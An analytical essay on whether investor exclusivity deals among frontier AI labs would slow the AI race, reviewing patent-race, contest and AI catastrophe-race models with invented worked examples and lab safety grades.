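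After a market fall, a leader would also need fewer promises to exclude a rival. In the example with ten investors who have $6 billion each, the leader needs promises from six to stop a rival from raising $30 billion. If the fall left each investor with $4 billion, promises from three would be enough, because the other seven would have only $28 billion. The rival might need less than $30 billion if the slump also made chips cheaper, but it would still owe rent on any long leases.

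However, the leader would have less to offer investors. If its shares were falling and its next round was hard to fill, few would give up a good deal elsewhere to invest in it. A leader short of cash could not easily pay for exclusivity, and might have to stop demanding it to attract any investors.

Which of these effects is stronger depends on who still has money. In June 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX were still losing money, according to Fortune (2026). Google and Meta could keep funding their labs from profits while independent labs competed for the remaining investors. An independent leader with plenty of cash would also be well placed, particularly if it had obtained binding promises during the boom, when investors thought they were giving up very little.

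## Whether fewer competitors means less effort: R&D races and contests

No lab has clearly closed because investors promised not to invest in it. If one did, the remaining labs would have to decide whether to spend more or less on getting ahead than they had before. Economists have modelled this decision since the late 1970s, mostly with patents in mind, and their answers conflict. Much of the conflict comes from seemingly technical assumptions, such as whether a company pays for its research in advance or month by month.

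### Paying for research in advance

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, imagined *n* identical companies trying to make the same discovery. Each invests an amount *x* once, at the start, which buys it a rate of discovery *h*(*x*). The chance that it has succeeded by time *t* is 1 − e^(−*h*(*x*)*t*), so its average wait is 1/*h*(*x*). Beyond some point, extra money adds less and less speed. The first company to succeed wins a prize *V*. The others win nothing and have still paid. If the rivals have a combined rate of discovery *a* and the interest rate is *r*, each company chooses *x* to make this as large as possible:

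*V* × *h*(*x*) / (*a* + *h*(*x*) + *r*) − *x*

Loury found that in a race between two or more companies, each invests less when another joins. The newcomer makes the others' investments less likely to earn a return, and every company pays the full cost of its investment whether or not it wins. Discovery still comes sooner on average, because the newcomer's investment speeds it up more than the others' cuts slow it down.

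In an invented example, the prize is $100 billion, the interest rate is zero, and a lab investing *x* billion dollars would take 10/√*x* years on average to make the discovery if it worked alone, so quadrupling its investment halves the wait. With three labs, each invests $11.1 billion, and the first discovery takes a year on average. If one lab leaves, the other two each raise their investment by only an eighth, to $12.5 billion, but keeping the total unchanged would require raising it by half. Total investment therefore falls from $33.3 billion to $25 billion, and the average wait grows to 17 months.

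Loury also concluded that each company invests more than is best for society, because it ignores how its own speed reduces the value of its rivals' investments. So companies in this model race too hard even when the discovery is harmless.

### Paying month by month

A year later, Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, kept most of Loury's model and changed how companies pay. Each company now pays a fixed cost *F* at the start and then spends *x* a year until somebody makes the discovery. It maximises:

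(*V* × *h*(*x*) − *x*) / (*a* + *h*(*x*) + *r*) − *F*

This reverses Loury's result for the individual company, which now spends more when a rival joins and less when a rival leaves. The table uses the same invented figures for both models, except that *x* is a yearly amount in the second.

| Labs | In advance: each lab pays | In advance: average wait | Month by month: each lab pays | Month by month: average wait |
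|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $12.5 billion | 17 months | $11.1 billion a year | 18 months |
| 3 | $11.1 billion | 12 months | $16.0 billion a year | 10 months |
| 4 | $9.4 billion | 10 months | $18.4 billion a year | 7 months |

The reversal happens because a lab that pays for research month by month can stop paying as soon as any lab wins. A new rival reduces the lab's chance of winning but also shortens the time it expects to keep paying, which removes most of the discouraging effect that rivals have in Loury's model.

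Another incentive then matters more. A lab that wins now gives up the chance of winning later. With two labs in the example, staying in the race is worth $33.3 billion to each of them, so winning today adds only $66.7 billion. With three labs, staying in the race is worth $20 billion and winning adds $80 billion. A lab with more rivals has less to lose by ending the race quickly, so it spends more on speed.

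AI developers pay in both ways. Anthropic's $518 billion of compute that it largely cannot cancel looks like Loury's investment, because Anthropic has to pay for it no matter who wins. But once a data centre is running, a lab can decide each month how many of its chips to use for research, how many to use for customers, and whether to rent some out, as SpaceX has done. Those choices are closer to Lee and Wilde's model. A lab that learned of a rival's closure might therefore sign a larger lease for future capacity while moving some of its existing chips from research to customers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also models this kind of choice about research compute. In that model, labs share a risk of catastrophe, and having more labs generally makes each one race harder.

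In both the 1979 and 1980 models, the first discovery comes later if a lab leaves the race. This assumes that the lab's work ends when it leaves, but when Inflection and Adept gave up, many of their researchers went to Microsoft and Amazon.

A third answer, from Sah and Stiglitz's *The Invariance of R&D to the Number of Firms in the Industry* (1987), is that the number of companies makes no difference. This can happen when one company can run several projects at once. Suppose each project costs $10 billion and has a 20% chance of success, and that success is worth $100 billion to a lab only if no other lab succeeds. An extra project is then worth something only if all the others fail, whoever owns them. A fourth project is worth 100 × 0.2 × 0.8³, or $10.2 billion, which just covers its cost. A fifth is worth only $8.2 billion, so there will be four projects whether one lab runs them all or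 four labs run one each. If a lab closed and abandoned its project, a surviving lab would have a reason to start another.

That is an extreme case, because it assumes the survivor can find the money and people for the extra project. It is still a useful warning against using the number of labs to measure how much research they do.

### A contest for a fixed prize

Economists often leave out the timing of discovery and model a race as a contest, in which rivals spend resources to win a prize and all of them lose what they spent. *Caps on Political Lobbying* traces one version to Gordon Tullock, who was studying lobbying in 1980. In its simplest form, this version works like a lottery in which every dollar buys one ticket, so a lab's chance of winning equals its share of total spending.

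If a lab spends *x* and its rivals together spend *y*, the lab expects to earn *Vx*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*. It stops adding money when another dollar would bring in exactly one dollar, which happens when *Vy*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1. With *n* equal labs, *y* is (*n* − 1)*x*, so each spends (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*² and together they spend (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*.

Going from three labs to two raises each remaining lab's spending from 0.222*V* to 0.25*V* and cuts the total from 0.667*V* to 0.5*V*. Going from four to three raises each remaining lab's spending from 0.188*V* to 0.222*V* and cuts the total from 0.75*V* to 0.667*V*. So in this contest, the remaining labs each spend more when one leaves, but never enough to replace what that lab was spending.

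The pattern is the same as Loury's because his race is also a contest if the interest rate is zero. Each company's chance of winning is then its share of the combined rate of discovery. Baye and Hoppe (2003), in *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*, connected the two kinds of model more generally.

In this contest, a lab would profit from buying out a rival's investors only when the field is already very small. After its spending, each of *n* labs expects a profit of *V*/*n*². Going from three labs to two raises this from 0.111*V* to 0.25*V*, a gain of 0.139*V* for each remaining lab. That exceeds the 0.111*V* the third lab expected, so one remaining lab could fully compensate the third lab's investors for staying away and still come out ahead. With four labs it could not, because removing one would add 0.049*V* to each remaining lab's profit, while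 the departing lab had expected 0.0625*V*.

### Which competitor leaves

Removing a weak lab may have a very different effect from removing a strong one. Economists have studied this most closely in the all-pay auction, a contest in which the highest spender always wins and the losers don't get their money back.

Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *Rigging the lobbying process*, used the all-pay auction to derive what economists now call the exclusion principle. A politician who wants lobbyists to spend as much as possible may do best to exclude the one who values the prize most. If that lobbyist values it far more than the others do, they have little chance of winning and spend little. Excluding that lobbyist makes the others compete harder, which can raise total spending.

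Suppose that winning is worth 100 to one lab and 50 to another. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) point out in *The all-pay auction with complete information* that this gap can also represent a difference in ability, since a lab that gets twice as much progress from a dollar behaves like one that values the prize twice as highly.

Neither lab can settle on a fixed amount, because the other would either spend slightly more or give up, so each has to randomize its spending. The weaker lab will never spend more than 50, so the stronger one has no reason to either. In equilibrium, the stronger lab picks any amount between 0 and 50 with equal likelihood and spends 25 on average. The weaker lab stays out half the time and otherwise picks from the same range in the same way, so it averages 12.5. Together they spend 37.5 on average. *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions* (Gale and Stegeman, 1994) gives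 a formula for any two unequal labs. If winning is worth *v*₁ to the stronger lab and *v*₂ to the weaker, expected total spending is (*v*₁ + *v*₂)*v*₂/(2*v*₁).

Two labs that both value the prize at 50 always compete, and they spend an average of 25 each, or 50 in total. So if three labs value the prize at 100, 50 and 50, removing the lab that values it at 100 raises expected total spending from at most 37.5 to 50.

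The result is quite different with labs at 100, 90 and 50. Expected spending is 85.5, all of it from the top two, because the weakest lab's chance of winning would not justify spending anything. Without the lab at 90, the total drops to 37.5. The leader's average spending falls from 45 to 25, while the lab at 50 goes from spending nothing to spending 12.5 on average.

The table compares the all-pay auction with the lottery contest. In the lottery, if *k* labs take part, total spending is (*k* − 1) divided by the sum of 1/*v* over those labs. The table gives ranges where two equal labs trail a leader, because the all-pay auction then has many equilibria with different totals, as Baye and colleagues found in 1996.

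| What winning is worth to each lab | Who leaves | All-pay total, before and after | Lottery total, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 50, 50 | The lab at 100 | 36.2–37.5, then 50 | 40, then 25 |
| 100, 50, 50 | One lab at 50 | 36.2–37.5, then 37.5 | 40, then 33.3 |
| 100, 90, 50 | The lab at 90 | 85.5, then 37.5 | 48.6, then 33.3 |
| 100, 90, 50 | The lab at 50 | 85.5, then 85.5 | 48.6, then 47.4 |
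| 100, 90, 90 | One lab at 90 | 84.3–85.5, then 85.5 | 62.1, then 47.4 |

A leader uses exclusivity against its challengers and has the most reason to use it against close ones, such as Anthropic and xAI on OpenAI's 2024 list. The exclusion principle, which concerns removing the leader, is therefore unlikely to apply to these deals, since no leader would cut off its own funding. It could apply if a challenger, or a richer company from outside the race, cut off the leader's funding.

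The case of 100, 90 and 50 describes a leader with one serious challenger, where exclusivity lowers effort a great deal. Frontier AI has looked more like 100, 90 and 90. In an all-pay auction, removing one of two close challengers changes almost nothing, because the other keeps the leader working. To slow that race, exclusivity would have to remove every close challenger, including Google, whose funding investors can't cut off.

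In the lottery, by contrast, every departure in the table lowers the total, including the strongest lab's. Gale and Stegeman made the related objection that the exclusion principle depends on the highest bidder always winning. They designed a rule under which the strongest bidder wins only if it outbids the others by a set margin. A politician using that rule would collect more money and never want to exclude the strongest bidder.

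Nobody sets such a rule for AI labs, but luck has some of the same effect. A lab can outspend its rivals and still choose the wrong research direction, which makes the race more like a lottery. However, customers can switch quickly to a slightly better model, so a small advantage may bring in a large share of the revenue. The AI race probably falls between the two contests, and losing a close challenger would then lower total effort by an amount that depends heavily on which other labs are close.

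### Why close races are harder fought

Contests of this kind happen all at once, whereas labs can see who is ahead and adjust. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, studied two players moving towards a finishing line and found that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it were alone. The rival affects the winner only in the first stage, if at all. In such a race, removing a rival who has already fallen behind would not change the winner's effort.

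Harris and Vickers added luck to the race in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987). In their main model, the leader makes more effort than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap between them narrows. Grossman and Shapiro's *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987) reached a similar result for a patent that takes two stages to win. The leader does more research than the follower, and both do more if the follower catches up.

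Extending the month-by-month example shows how large this effect might be. Suppose a lab must make two discoveries to win the $100 billion. When both labs have one discovery left to make, each spends $11.1 billion a year, as before. When only one lab has made its first discovery, it spends $3.6 billion a year and the follower spends $1.6 billion. The follower is paying for a small chance of drawing level, after which it would still have another race to win. The leader can spend less because it knows the follower isn't trying very hard. If the follower does catch up, total spending rises from $5.2 billion to $22.2 billion a year, although the number of labs hasn't changed.

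So the distance between labs may matter more than how many there are. An exclusive deal that delays a level rival without closing it could reduce both labs' effort. One that closes a distant third lab might do nothing to slow two leaders who are level. (The example changes only the labs' positions. Unequal access to money, which exclusivity could also cause, is a separate matter.)

Daniel Zizzo's experiment, also called *Racing with uncertainty*, tested the 1987 model with human players and found only limited support for it. Leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and the race did not come close to a monopoly as the gap widened. Players who were level invested more near the end, but this may have been because players generally tended to invest more after making progress.

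Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found a clearer pattern. They had 94 people run 470 two-player races for a prize, using a different model in which players could benefit from each other's research. In each round, players chose an effort of 0, 1 or 2. Average effort was about 1.7 for players who were level, 1.5 for leaders and 0.9 for followers. In theory, a follower two or more points behind should have given up at once, allowing the leader to reduce effort. Many followers kept making an effort, even though players who started ahead won about 95% of the time. AI investors may give up more readily than students, or they may have better reasons to think that a trailing lab can recover.

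Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. *The effort effects of prizes in the second half of tournaments* (Lynch, 2005) found that Arabian horses ran the second half of a race faster when their closest competitor was nearer, and that jockeys tried harder when dropping a place would cost them more prize money.

Close rivals can also cooperate. Kassab and Xie describe a 2005 experiment by Silipo in which players could choose their research investment jointly. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started apart, but they stopped cooperating as they neared the end of the race. If labs behaved the same way, having fewer and more equal competitors might make an agreement to slow down easier to reach, but the agreement might still not last.

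### Competition and innovation across whole industries

The best-known evidence from real companies concerns competition for customers. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, studied 311 London-listed companies in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how thin an industry's profit margins were. Innovation rose with competition up to about the typical industry's level and then fell, forming an upside-down U.

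In their explanation, the effect of competition depends on whether companies are technologically level. Suppose a leader earns 100 and a company behind it earns nothing. Under mild competition, two level companies earn 40 each, so getting ahead is worth 60 and catching up is worth 40. Under fierce price competition, they earn only 10 each, so getting ahead is worth 90 and catching up is worth 10. More competition therefore makes level companies innovate to escape it, but discourages companies that are behind from catching up.

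Innovation rises and then falls as competition increases because competition also changes how many industries have evenly matched companies. When competition is mild, evenly matched companies have little reason to innovate and tend to stay matched, so a bit more competition pushes them to innovate. When competition is fierce, one company soon pulls ahead and the other has little reason to catch up, so more competition mainly discourages companies that have already fallen behind.

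Innovation can itself change profit margins, so Aghion and colleagues also used events that altered competition for other reasons, such as British privatisations and the creation of the European single market. The curve kept its shape. It was similar when they measured research spending instead of patents, but that result was based on far fewer observations and was not statistically significant. A later laboratory experiment by Aghion and other researchers (2018), which Kassab and Xie summarise, found that more competition increased research by companies level with their rivals and reduced it by those behind. This supports the explanation but doesn't show where the curve peaks in any real industry.

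In the 2005 model, every industry has exactly two companies, and competition rises when they find it harder to keep prices up. The horizontal axis of the curve measures that difficulty, not the number of labs. An exclusive deal would move an industry along the curve only if it allowed the surviving labs to charge more. If those labs were level, the model implies that easier profits would weaken their incentive to get ahead. The data are consistent with this, since the curve was steeper in industries whose companies were technologically close. A lab that had fallen behind might respond to the same higher prices by trying harder, because catching up would be worth more.

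*Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) surveyed the wider literature and concluded that economic theory offers no universal prediction about how competition affects innovation. Competition usually strengthens the incentive to innovate if an inventor can stop others from using the same idea. Gilbert traces this to Kenneth Arrow, who pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist's new invention partly replaces profits it already earns. A company that earns 60 from an old technology and would earn 100 from a new one gains only 40 by inventing it, whereas a newcomer would gain the full 100. An exclusive deal that keeps out a new lab may therefore remove the developer with the most to gain from a breakthrough.

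If others can discover and use the same idea independently, each additional rival tends to reduce a discovery's value, and competition can be bad for research. AI developers are closer to this situation. They can keep methods secret for a while, but they can't prevent a competitor from independently developing a similar model. On this argument, a lab with fewer rivals could expect to profit longer from each advance and would have more reason to pay for it.

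Gilbert reviewed the evidence and found little sign that monopoly or highly concentrated markets encourage companies to invent new products, and some sign that more competitive markets do. For new production methods, he found modest support for the idea that large companies benefit more, because they can apply a saving to more output. An AI model can be both a product and a production method, since labs sell it to customers and use it in their own research.

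Gilbert, drawing on work by John Sutton, raises a further difficulty for all these studies. The number of companies in an industry depends partly on how much they spend. When competing requires a very large sunk investment, only a few companies can earn enough to justify it. In a field with few labs and enormous budgets, the spending may therefore have driven other labs out, even if it looks as though having fewer competitors made the remaining labs spend more.

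## How the number of developers affects speed and catastrophe in AI race models

In models of patent races and contests, the prize is harmless and racing only wastes the losers' money. Models of AI races add the chance that the winner's work causes a disaster that harms every lab, which gives a lab a reason to hold back even if research costs it nothing. In most of these models, each additional rival weakens that reason, so fewer labs means less danger. But there are exceptions, and the models' assumptions about a lab leaving the race don't fit exclusive deals well.

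### Giving up safety to win

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that much of this literature starts from. Each lab has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a lab down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the lab with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The probability that this AI is safe equals the winner's *s*, and if it is not safe, it causes a disaster.

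A lab values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival wins safely, the lab gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A lab with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two labs know each other's capabilities and one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. Winning is therefore worth at most *s* − Δ to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower overtakes if *s* − Δ is larger than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. To stay in front, the leader must keep its safety at or below Δ/*e*, so it chooses exactly that, or complete safety if its lead is at least *e*. If the enmity *e* is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance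 of disaster is 70%. If the enmity is 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6.

With more labs, the same rule applies to the top two. The average gap between the best and second-best of *n* labs is µ/(*n* + 1), which is a third of µ for two labs and a sixth for five. If µ is at most *e*, the average catastrophe probability is therefore 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)). Adding labs makes the race more dangerous because another lab is more likely to be close behind the leader.

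The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to different values of µ and *e*. A high µ means skill counts for more than skipping precautions. In the last column, each lab knows only its own capability.

| Labs | µ = 1, *e* = 1 | µ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | µ = 4, *e* = 0.5 | µ = 4, *e* = 0.5, rivals' capabilities unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 41.7% | 12.0% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 75.0% | 53.1% | 17.2% | 3.1% |
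| 4 | 80.0% | 61.3% | 22.1% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 67.2% | 26.5% | 4.0% |

The pattern partly reverses in the last column, where three labs are safer than two. A lab that doesn't know its rivals' capabilities takes risks only if its own capability is low, and with more labs, the winner is less likely to be a weak one. With an enmity of 0.5, three labs are safer than two only when µ exceeds about 2.7, by which point the probability of catastrophe has already fallen to about 10%. If enmity is below one-seventh, three labs are safer than two under the formula at every value of µ, including values at which disaster is likely.

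Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging labs to merge as the most helpful way to reduce their number. The effect depends on which labs remain. For example, if three labs have capabilities of 1, 0.8 and 0.3, know each other's positions and have an enmity of 1, the leader is ahead by 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Losing the second lab would increase the lead to 0.7 and reduce the chance to 30%, while losing the third would change nothing. An exclusive deal is most likely to succeed against a small lab with few other sources of money, and if that lab is a distant third, its disappearance does not affect safety in this model.

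Enmity matters as much as the number of labs. In the formula for small µ, going from four labs to three lowers *n* + 1 from 5 to 4, but a 25% rise in enmity cancels the benefit exactly. Trying to cut off a rival's funding could easily raise enmity, and if the rival survives, the number of labs doesn't fall to offset it.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a pledge by every lab to give away part of any enormous profits. The pledge makes losing less painful because some of the winner's gains go to causes the losers also care about. If the labs valued those causes as highly as their own success, pledging a fifth of the prize would cut effective enmity by a fifth. In the small-µ formula, that would lower the probability of catastrophe as much as removing one of four labs.

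### What it takes to make a lab wait a month

In Gan's model, labs choose how fast to go, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model they choose how careful to be. Gan's race starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab puts 5% of its compute into safety research and divides the rest between capability research and serving customers. If a catastrophe happens at any lab, every lab loses what it stood to gain.

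Slower capability research gives safety researchers more time to make later, more powerful systems less dangerous. It also prolongs exposure to systems that are already dangerous, but the extra time for safety matters more in the main version of the model. Gan defines the value of a month, *V*, as the amount by which delaying every lab by a month lowers cumulative hazard, *H*. *H* is the risk added up over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

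If just one of *N* labs delays by a month, *H* falls by only *V*/*N*. Every lab benefits from this, but the lab that waits counts only its own benefit. Against that, it gives up two things. It receives its winnings a month later, which costs it the monthly interest rate *r*. It also has a smaller chance of winning the commercial prize, which costs it κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*. Here κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs could gain together. The lab waits only if *V*/*N* is at least as large as the sum of these costs. Multiplying by *N* gives the condition

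*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. If the labs decided together, their hurdle would be only *r*, because one of them would get the prize no matter how long they all waited.

The main calibration has three labs, with *r* at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and π at one half. The hurdle is then about 8.3% a month, 33 times what it would be if the labs decided together. Interest accounts for 0.25 percentage points of the hurdle, the benefit to other labs that each lab ignores for 0.5, and the contest for the prize for the remaining 7.5.

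That split understates the importance of the ignored benefit. A lab that counts only a third of the benefit of waiting gives three times as much weight to everything it could gain by hurrying, including the prize. Without the contest, labs in the model put 0.33% of their compute into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 12%. If they compete for the prize but take full account of the danger their own research adds, they put in 3.1%, and the probability is 33%. If they compete and also ignore part of that danger, they put in 50%, and the probability is 75%.

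The hurdle rises with the number of labs, from 5.0% a month with two to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four.

| Labs | Compute used for capability research | Length of the race | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, deciding together | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three labs would put half their compute into research. The row for three labs is therefore an input, and the other rows are calculated from the inputs using the model. With a catastrophe probability of 25% for three racing labs, the hurdle is only 1.7% a month, and coordination lowers the probability by 21 percentage points instead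 of 69.

Even if the figures are right, the benefit of losing a lab depends very much on how many there are. Going from three labs to two lowers the probability of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, and going from four to three lowers it by 6. Going from five to four has no effect, because four labs already put every available chip into research. There are already five labs without counting Chinese ones: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

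The table also assumes that the total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs, so each lab is more dangerous when there are two than when there are four. Gan also tried keeping the danger from each lab fixed, which would make sense if every lab that trains a very powerful system has its own chance of losing control of it. The hurdle is then 7.5% a month with two labs, 8.3% with three, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five. Each lab therefore tries about as hard in a field of five as in a field of two, and going from four labs to three makes the remaining labs slightly faster. Total risk still rises with the number of labs in the cases Gan calculated (one to five labs), because more labs can cause a catastrophe.

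In this variant, going from three labs to two helps less than in the table. A case Gan calculated for another purpose gives a rough idea of the effect's size. One of three labs cuts its research to almost nothing, so it hardly competes for the prize and adds little danger. The other two reduce their research only from 50% to 35%, and the catastrophe probability falls to 57%.

### When two labs might slow down together

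Each lab in Gan's model picks one speed and keeps it, but real labs can watch each other and react. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two labs that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the more capable lab is ahead of safety knowledge. The labs can avoid all risk by advancing no faster than safety knowledge does, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

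Suppose both labs' profits would grow by 20% a year if they raced, and safety knowledge advances at half the labs' top speed. Pacing then lowers their annual growth by 10 percentage points. If racing carries a constant hazard, both labs do better by pacing together than by racing together if the hazard exceeds 10% a year. That doesn't guarantee they will pace. Fudenberg and Koh found that two labs always race when the danger is low, and that racing is not an equilibrium when the danger is high. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other. Faster safety progress and more patient labs make pacing easier to sustain.

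The number of labs is the same in all of these cases. If exclusive deals reduced the field to two labs, those two could still race at full speed or hold each other back. Their view of the danger might matter more than the absence of a third lab.

### Releasing now or learning from a rival

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models how two labs decide when to release systems that may be unsafe. Each lab can release its system immediately or test it first and release it later. Releasing a system reveals whether it is safe, and the lab can withdraw it if it isn't. A lab that waits can also learn from what happens to its rival's system, because systems built in similar ways tend to have similar faults. But if a lab releases alone and its system turns out to be safe, it keeps more than half of the customers when its rival arrives.

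Suppose a safe system earns 1 in each period and an unsafe one costs 1 in liability. A system has a 55% chance of being unsafe, and tests would always detect an unsafe system. Releasing an untested system loses 0.10 on average in the first period (0.45 − 0.55), so the two labs would earn the most in total if both waited for tests. Whether they wait depends on how much being first is worth.

- If the systems always share the same faults and the first lab keeps 80% of the customers, being first is worth 0.135. That exceeds the loss of 0.10, so both labs release immediately, whatever they expect of each other.
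- If the faults are unrelated, both systems are safe less often, so the labs are less likely to end up competing for customers. Being first is then worth only 0.06. A lab that expected to release alone would wait. But if both release, they share the market and the loss, so each loses only 0.05, and a lab that expects its rival to release will do the same.
- If the systems share the same faults and the first lab keeps only 60% of the customers, being first is worth 0.045, and both wait.

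A single developer would wait in all three cases. The first two show how competition can lead to early release, and why early release is more likely when developers have similar systems.

Competition can also make labs wait longer to release their systems. Suppose the systems share the same faults, tests detect 80% of unsafe systems, the first lab keeps 60% of the customers and the chance that a system is unsafe is 59%. The labs would earn more in total if at least one released immediately, but neither does, because each would rather see what happens to the other's system. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry. The delay is probably good for everyone else if an unsafe system would do great harm to society.

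Choi and colleagues compare competing labs to labs that agree on when to release. An exclusive deal doesn't produce such an agreement. It might remove one lab from a group of five or six, leaving the others to compete as before.

A single developer would not necessarily be careful enough either. With perfect tests and a liability of 1, it releases its system immediately if the chance that the system is unsafe is below 50%. Suppose an unsafe system would do 100 worth of damage to society and a safe one would give consumers benefits worth 3. Under Choi and colleagues' formula, immediate release would then be best for society only if the chance were below 3.8%. Removing rivals would not lower the developer's threshold to that level, but raising its liability to 25 would.

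### What the models leave out about exclusive deals

These models all reduce the number of labs by leaving one out. Nobody pays to remove it, and the other labs get none of its assets. A real attempt to remove a rival could be expensive and might fail.

Suppose a campaign for exclusivity has a 10% chance of closing one of the three labs in Gan's main scenario. Closing it would lower the probability of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, so the campaign lowers it by 2.2 points on average. If a failed campaign raised the probability by 2.5 points by making the three labs more hostile or more hurried, the campaign would do more harm than good. The 10% and the 2.5 points are invented, but OpenAI's 2024 request evidently didn't close any of the labs it named.

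When a lab closes, others usually take over its chips and hire its researchers. Gan's model can't be used to predict the effect of this, because its labs limit their research out of fear of catastrophe rather than for lack of chips, and they gain nothing from serving customers. If two surviving labs each received half of a third lab's compute, they could do the same amount of research with a smaller share of their chips and would have no reason to do more. Real labs, however, are often short of chips. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner on average, although consolidation can still improve welfare in some circumstances.

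The models also leave out some differences between labs. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, labs differ in capability but fear disaster equally. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two identical players and lists this as a limitation. Choi and colleagues note that real companies differ in their approach to safety.

### Losing a careful lab

An expert panel graded nine AI companies on safety for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic received a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In 2024, OpenAI asked investors to avoid a list of companies that included both the highest-graded company and one of the lowest, so a request like this targets rivals whether or not they are careful.

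The grades are judgments about the companies' practices and can't be converted into chances of disaster. But an invented example shows why the difference could matter. Suppose three labs are equally likely to win the race, and their chances of causing a disaster if they win are 5%, 10% and 15%. If only the winner can cause a disaster, the overall chance is 10%. Removing the most careful lab raises it to 12.5%, and removing the most reckless lowers it to 7.5%. If each lab has the same chance of causing a disaster whether or not it wins, the overall chance is 27.3%, and removing even the most careful lab lowers it to 23.5%. These figures assume that the remaining labs don't change their behaviour.

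So the argument for keeping a careful lab in the race is strongest if the first lab to reach some capability determines what happens to everyone else. It also depends on the lab staying careful. No company scored above C− on existential safety, the part of the index that covers the most extreme risks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their systems became too dangerous, and some cited what competitors might do. This is direct evidence for the models' assumption that rivals affect how careful labs are willing to be. It also suggests that competition may narrow the difference between a careful lab and the rest.

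Rivals can also push each other to be safer. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on proposals to combine Western AI development into one project, lists several ways this could happen. Labs may examine competitors' systems for faults, publish safety research to look more responsible, or build safer products if customers want and can recognise them. A lab with no rivals would have less reason to do any of this.

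### Fewer labs and more concentrated power

Forethought objects to a single project mainly because it would concentrate power. With several labs, many people outside each one have the skill to notice its wrongdoing and a motive to expose it. Competition also encourages labs to sell their best systems widely instead of keeping them private. A single project could keep its most capable systems to itself, and might more easily make them secretly loyal to a few people. In the worst case, a small group could use such systems to take control of a country.

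Forethought expects a merger to reduce racing among Western labs, though perhaps not by much, because regulation could also restrain several competing labs. The effect on China is unclear. Combining the West's chips might create a larger lead, which the merged project could use to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by combining its own projects and trying harder to steal the Western project's work. Forethought's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good overall, but it is very uncertain.

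Exclusive deals wouldn't concentrate AI development nearly that much. If one of five or six labs closed, several others would still have the expertise to examine each other's work. So the danger to weigh against any reduction in racing is smaller than the one Forethought describes, at least until only two or three labs remain.

In one respect, though, reducing the number of labs through exclusive deals is worse than merging them deliberately. A government that created a single project could require outside checks on it and let other companies compete to sell access to its models, although Forethought doubts that such rules would hold once the project became very powerful. A lab that outlasted its rivals by signing exclusive deals with their investors would not have had to accept such rules.

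## What happens when the leader gains money and others fall behind

An exclusive deal is less likely to put a lab out of business than to give the leader somewhat more money and leave its rivals with somewhat less. Its effect on racing then depends on how labs divide their money between speed and safety, and how that division changes as they get richer or poorer.

### Speed and safety from one budget

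*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms that must divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the chance of doom but delays AGI. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, so AGI tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

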